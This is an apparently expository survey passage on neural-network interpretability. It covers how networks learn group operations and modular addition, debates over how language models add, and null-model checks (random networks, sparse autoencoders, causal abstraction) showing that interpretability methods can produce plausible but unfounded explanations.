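Wu and colleagues also showed how the two accounts fit together. In the three-cup example, every matrix moves the triangle's corners onto one another. If the triangle rests on a side 2 units long, the corners' horizontal positions are −1, 0 and 1. Doubling these gives the values in the coset example. A neuron can therefore record the horizontal position of the corner where a shuffle sends a particular cup. That position is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as in the representation account, and depends only on where the cup goes, as in the coset account. With five cups, the corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

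Two of the representations for five cups use 4 × 4 matrices, but in the earlier work networks learned one of them much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues explained this by finding that the more common one needs a set of only five points, while the other needs ten. A network needs a neuron for every pair of points, so the first takes at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

They then used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. One can always find the exact accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, but that requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a shorter calculation, in four steps:

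1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network. If the new explanation holds, the lead is the same for every pair, so one pair is enough.
3. Calculate the most that differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get those right.

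If the right answer leads by 10 points under the explanation, for example, and the real network's differences from it can reduce that lead by at most 8, the right answer must also win in the real network. A false explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false, because the calculation checks the real network's parameters. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a tight bound and a short proof are in tension. The trade-off resembles the one in description length.

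Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five cups. Checking a network with their explanation took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The explanation guaranteed close to 100 percent accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for most of the others, and the guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4 percent. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get useful guarantees from the representation account alone, because it does not describe how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

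A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because turning an informal explanation into a calculation involves choices, some of which may be too pessimistic. But in 45 of the 100 networks, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from their own explanation, such as missing pairs of points. All 100 networks had the patterns that both earlier teams had described in individual neurons, so those patterns are real, but they do not determine how the neurons work together. Nobody has fully explained the networks that departed from Wu and colleagues' explanation.

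### One scheme for clocks, pizzas and cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that clocks, pizzas and coset networks all follow one general scheme. The scheme resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because each remainder narrows the number down to a coset and only 10 is in both.

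A neuron that responds to a single frequency can do something similar. For addition mod 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to all numbers that have the same remainder when divided by 6. No such sets exist for 67, which is prime, but 11 × 6 is one less than 67, so the neuron responds almost identically to numbers that are six apart. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that get similar responses an approximate coset. In their scheme, the network uses each of a few frequencies to narrow down the answer, then combines the results.

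They proved that few frequencies are needed for modular addition. For modulus 113, their theorem implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by a tenth of its own score. The number required grows only as the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed the same pattern. They also replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, including the types known as "clocks" and "pizzas", usually without reducing accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, the fit also required waves that depend on a + b.

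The prediction of logarithmic growth succeeded, but the evidence for approximate cosets is less independent than it seems. McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron that follows their wave formula fires on an approximate coset, so finding the waves guarantees finding the cosets. The scheme also leaves out the details that distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, so predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires the separate formulas.

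McCracken and colleagues suggest that the scheme extends to all groups, but did not test groups between modular addition and shuffles. They also do not know why adding a layer or a trainable table for the inputs makes networks use far fewer frequencies.

### Addition in large language models

Researchers disagree about how language models add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued that these models represent numbers geometrically and use that geometry to add them. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. In their account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain remainder. For 47 + 35, one neuron might raise the probability of answers in the eighties and another that of answers ending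 in 2, which together give 82.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they predict some of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 2 has a period of 10, and a trigonometric procedure would also produce neurons with regular periods. Even when a neuron responds to a range of answers, its response could be part of a wave with a long period.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether addition relies on the same neurons when a sum appears as an equation, as Python code or in a word problem. In three Llama models, they ranked neurons in the later layers by how much each affected the answer, and selected those that ranked highly in all three formats. The largest model preserved nearly all of its performance on addition when they kept between 100 and 500 of these neurons per layer and replaced the others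 in those layers with their average activity. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

They also took problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. These results show that the shared neurons matter in all three formats, but not that they compute the answer by heuristics. Both runs had the same right answer, so copying neurons that merely carry that answer would also correct the error. Part of the calculation could also take place in attention and the earlier layers, which the tests left intact.

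Naganna and colleagues classified the neurons by the patterns they responded to. For addition, 54 percent of the shared neurons had the same set of pattern types in all three formats, well above chance. But the classification included only heuristics, and one of the most common types was a response to the answer's remainder, which both accounts predict. The study did not test the trigonometric account, so the disagreement remains open. A more direct test would be to move one number's representation part of the way round a circle inside the model. If the model adds by trigonometry, its answer should change by the corresponding amount.

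## Testing descriptions of networks against chance, 2024 to 2026

Networks that add mod 53 cannot use cosets, yet they passed several tests that had seemed to support the coset account. Researchers can similarly check almost any method for explaining networks by applying it to a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many such checks and finds that standard methods often return plausible explanations of random networks.

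### A dead fish in a brain scanner

The title comes from a real experiment. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner measures a signal in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. The researchers compared each voxel's signal while a photograph was showing with its signal during rest, and counted the voxel as active if a difference that large would occur by chance only one time in a thousand.

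Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the test, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. With that many tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance, and neighbouring voxels tend to vary together, so false positives cluster. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained. In a later journal article on the salmon, Bennett and colleagues reported that 67 of 260 brain-scanning studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made no such correction.

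*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* examines BERT, a language model from Google, with randomized parameters. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Some of the main components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

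Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon, but it does not explain the probe's success. A random network scrambles its input, but different words still produce different activations, so a probe can learn which patterns go with words like "awful". The probe picks up real information, but it comes from the words, and the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

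### Four kinds of failure

The paper separates four problems that researchers often lump together. One is estimation error, where a result depends on the particular sample, the random starting point or the number of tests, as with the salmon's 16 voxels. Another is misspecification, where none of the candidate explanations fits well but the method still returns the best one. The five force formulas from the orbit network are a likely example of misspecification.

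A third problem is measuring something other than what one claims to measure, such as treating a probe's success at detecting sentiment as evidence that the network itself computes sentiment.

The remaining problem, which the paper describes as the deepest, is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In its example, a tiny network takes an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. Someone looking for the part that carries X to the output could propose A alone, B alone, or both.

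| Proposed explanation | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations predict the output correctly when nobody intervenes. Choosing the shortest leaves a tie between A and B, which no simplicity rule can break because they are mirror images. Setting A and B separately shows that both matter. The interventions to try are obvious here, but finding them in a large network is an unsolved problem.

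### Comparing trained networks with random ones

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should first state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The questions might be about the network's ordinary outputs or about what happens when someone changes an activation.

They then build null networks, such as copies with random parameters, and apply the same method to them. If k of B null networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

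p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

If none of 100 null networks scores as well as the network being tested, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Researchers should also report how much the explanation varies with the data and other choices. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

Schuster's count of simple ratios in spectra was a test of this kind, but such tests are much easier with networks because researchers can build as many null networks as they like. They still have to choose which features of the original network to keep, as Hayes and Tremaine did with their random planetary systems. Randomising every parameter tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the trained table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and randomising only the later layers, tests whether those layers add anything to the table.

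The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for comparison in each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the words. Training may also have taught BERT something about sentiment, since the later layers were beginning to outperform the random ones and a test on 1,000 sentences could miss a modest gain.

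The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia, a family of openly available language models. In the 160-million-parameter version, the table alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing its output through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained network's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the paper describes the improvement as slight. It amounts to so many standard deviations because the random networks differed very little from one another. Most of the information was already in the table, so comparing the trained network only with guessing would have overstated what its layers added.

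### Sparse autoencoders in random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction, and nearly all the z's are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature that the network uses, such as "this is a legal term". The superposition theory is that networks store more features than they have dimensions. If so, this would be a way to separate the features.

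In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. They used another language model to describe the text that activated each feature. They then gave that model its description and text with some words marked, and had it predict whether the feature had activated on the marked words.

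The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the gap between them was larger in small models. In a control, the researchers replaced each word with fresh random noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance. So the scoring detects something, but much of it is present before any training.

A typical feature in the random networks responded to one or a few words, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, which suggests that they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is poor evidence of what sparse autoencoders have found in trained networks, not that they find nothing there.

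Later work randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders to trained language models while keeping either the autoencoders' directions or the patterns that activate them at or near random values.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
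| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading known concepts from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the three partly random designs let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. This leaves a lot of room for learning, so the design is a weaker null model than it sounds.

Their other experiment avoids this problem by using artificial data with 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. Four designs of sparse autoencoder each reproduced about 71 percent of the variance, but one found 43 percent of the features and the other three found only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them the most common ones.

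### 45,702 explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of a network they would find if they checked every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

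They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed. They found 85, with an average of 536 consistent readings each. A reading assigns a logical step, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. They also searched in the other direction, starting with two ways of computing XOR and looking for places in the network where the steps might happen. They tested each place by changing its activations and checking whether the output changed as it should if the steps happened there. They found 159 places that passed perfectly, including some for each way of computing XOR.

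In total there are 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Specifying one takes more than 15 bits, while XOR's full truth table takes only four bits. Preferring the sparsest circuits also failed to identify a single explanation.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which are much larger than these networks but also do many more tasks, and nobody can enumerate their circuits. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. But training a network to do up to four such tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because less of the network was unused. A somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

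### When the translation does the work

Interventions are meant to keep researchers from mistaking a plausible story for a mechanism. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a general theory of how to use them, partly to avoid what it calls "just-so" stories. Under this theory, an algorithm explains a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

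Suppose a language model is given "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and predicts "Juana". It might do this with an algorithm that records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test this, researchers run the model on two texts, one where the giver was named first and one where the giver was named second, and copy the part of the activations that should hold the record from one run to the other. If the model uses this algorithm, its prediction should switch to the other name.

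The record is rarely in a few particular neurons, so researchers first convert the activations into new coordinates and train the conversion to make such swaps succeed. They usually allow only simple conversions, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, essentially any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task. The proof requires some other conditions, mainly that every layer preserves all the information about the input. A flexible enough conversion can compute the algorithm itself, much as the single constant in Boué's formula contained all the data.

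The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but their experiments went further. With a flexible conversion, Pythia models with random parameters passed 100 percent of the swaps in the mango task, although they could not do the task at all. Rotations came close only in a fully trained model. In practice, though, flexible conversions did not fit every algorithm. In another task, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of conversion, perhaps because even the flexible conversion was too small.

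The obvious remedy is to count the conversion as part of the explanation's description length. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, simpler conversions became sufficient as training went on, so the conversion's complexity distinguished trained from random networks when the score did not. But the researchers see no principled way to limit that complexity. Allowing only rotations avoids the problem by assuming that networks store information in a simple form, and there is evidence that they do not always.

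### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Random networks cannot show whether an explanation of a trained network will hold for new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such explanations hold. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict the next closing bracket, the network had to find the most recent bracket still open.

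Researchers often study a neural network by keeping only the few dimensions of its activations that vary most. Friedman and colleagues did this to the part of a network trained on nested brackets that locates the open bracket. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was almost always right, but the simplified version often made different predictions. The simplification kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting level was odd or even, but lost finer details that the network needed for the new cases.

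Simplifying a network can also make it look better than it is. When the researchers made the network attend only to the bracket it weighted most heavily, its predictions matched the original's on new arrangements. But with nesting deeper than 10 levels, the simplified version was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75 percent of the time.

They found a similar problem in networks trained on Java programs. One component seemed to copy words from earlier in a program. When they simplified it, 75 percent of predictions of repeated words stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61 percent did in other languages. They found no such gap for Java programs with deeper nesting, perhaps because real programs contain other clues to which bracket comes next.

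*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a likely reason for these failures, which is that a feature's variance is a poor guide to its importance. One of the paper's networks had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The two dimensions that varied most were enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but the hard feature could be identified no better than chance until the researchers kept at least four.

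### Whether a useful description is enough

Many researchers hope to find the one algorithm that a network really runs. A more pragmatic view is that a description is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, even if other descriptions work equally well. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

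*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view, but argues that usefulness must also be tested against a null model, because a benchmark without one can reward meaningless explanations. It adds that researchers who want the one true algorithm need evidence that singles it out, so non-identifiability is still a problem for them.

The pragmatic view is reasonable as long as people use a description only where they have tested it. Sommerfeld's orbits give the right energies for electrons but the wrong ones for pions. In the network with two copies of its input, the description "A produces the behaviour" predicts every ordinary output, but disabling A would not switch the behaviour off, because B would still produce it.

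A pragmatist can reply that the tests should then include disabling A, or anything else people plan to do. This works when people know their plans in advance. It helps less when the explanation is meant to predict what a network will do in untried situations, because passing one test on new cases does not guarantee passing the next. For example, the bracket network that attended to a single bracket matched the original on every new arrangement up to the familiar depth, and differed only when brackets were nested more deeply.
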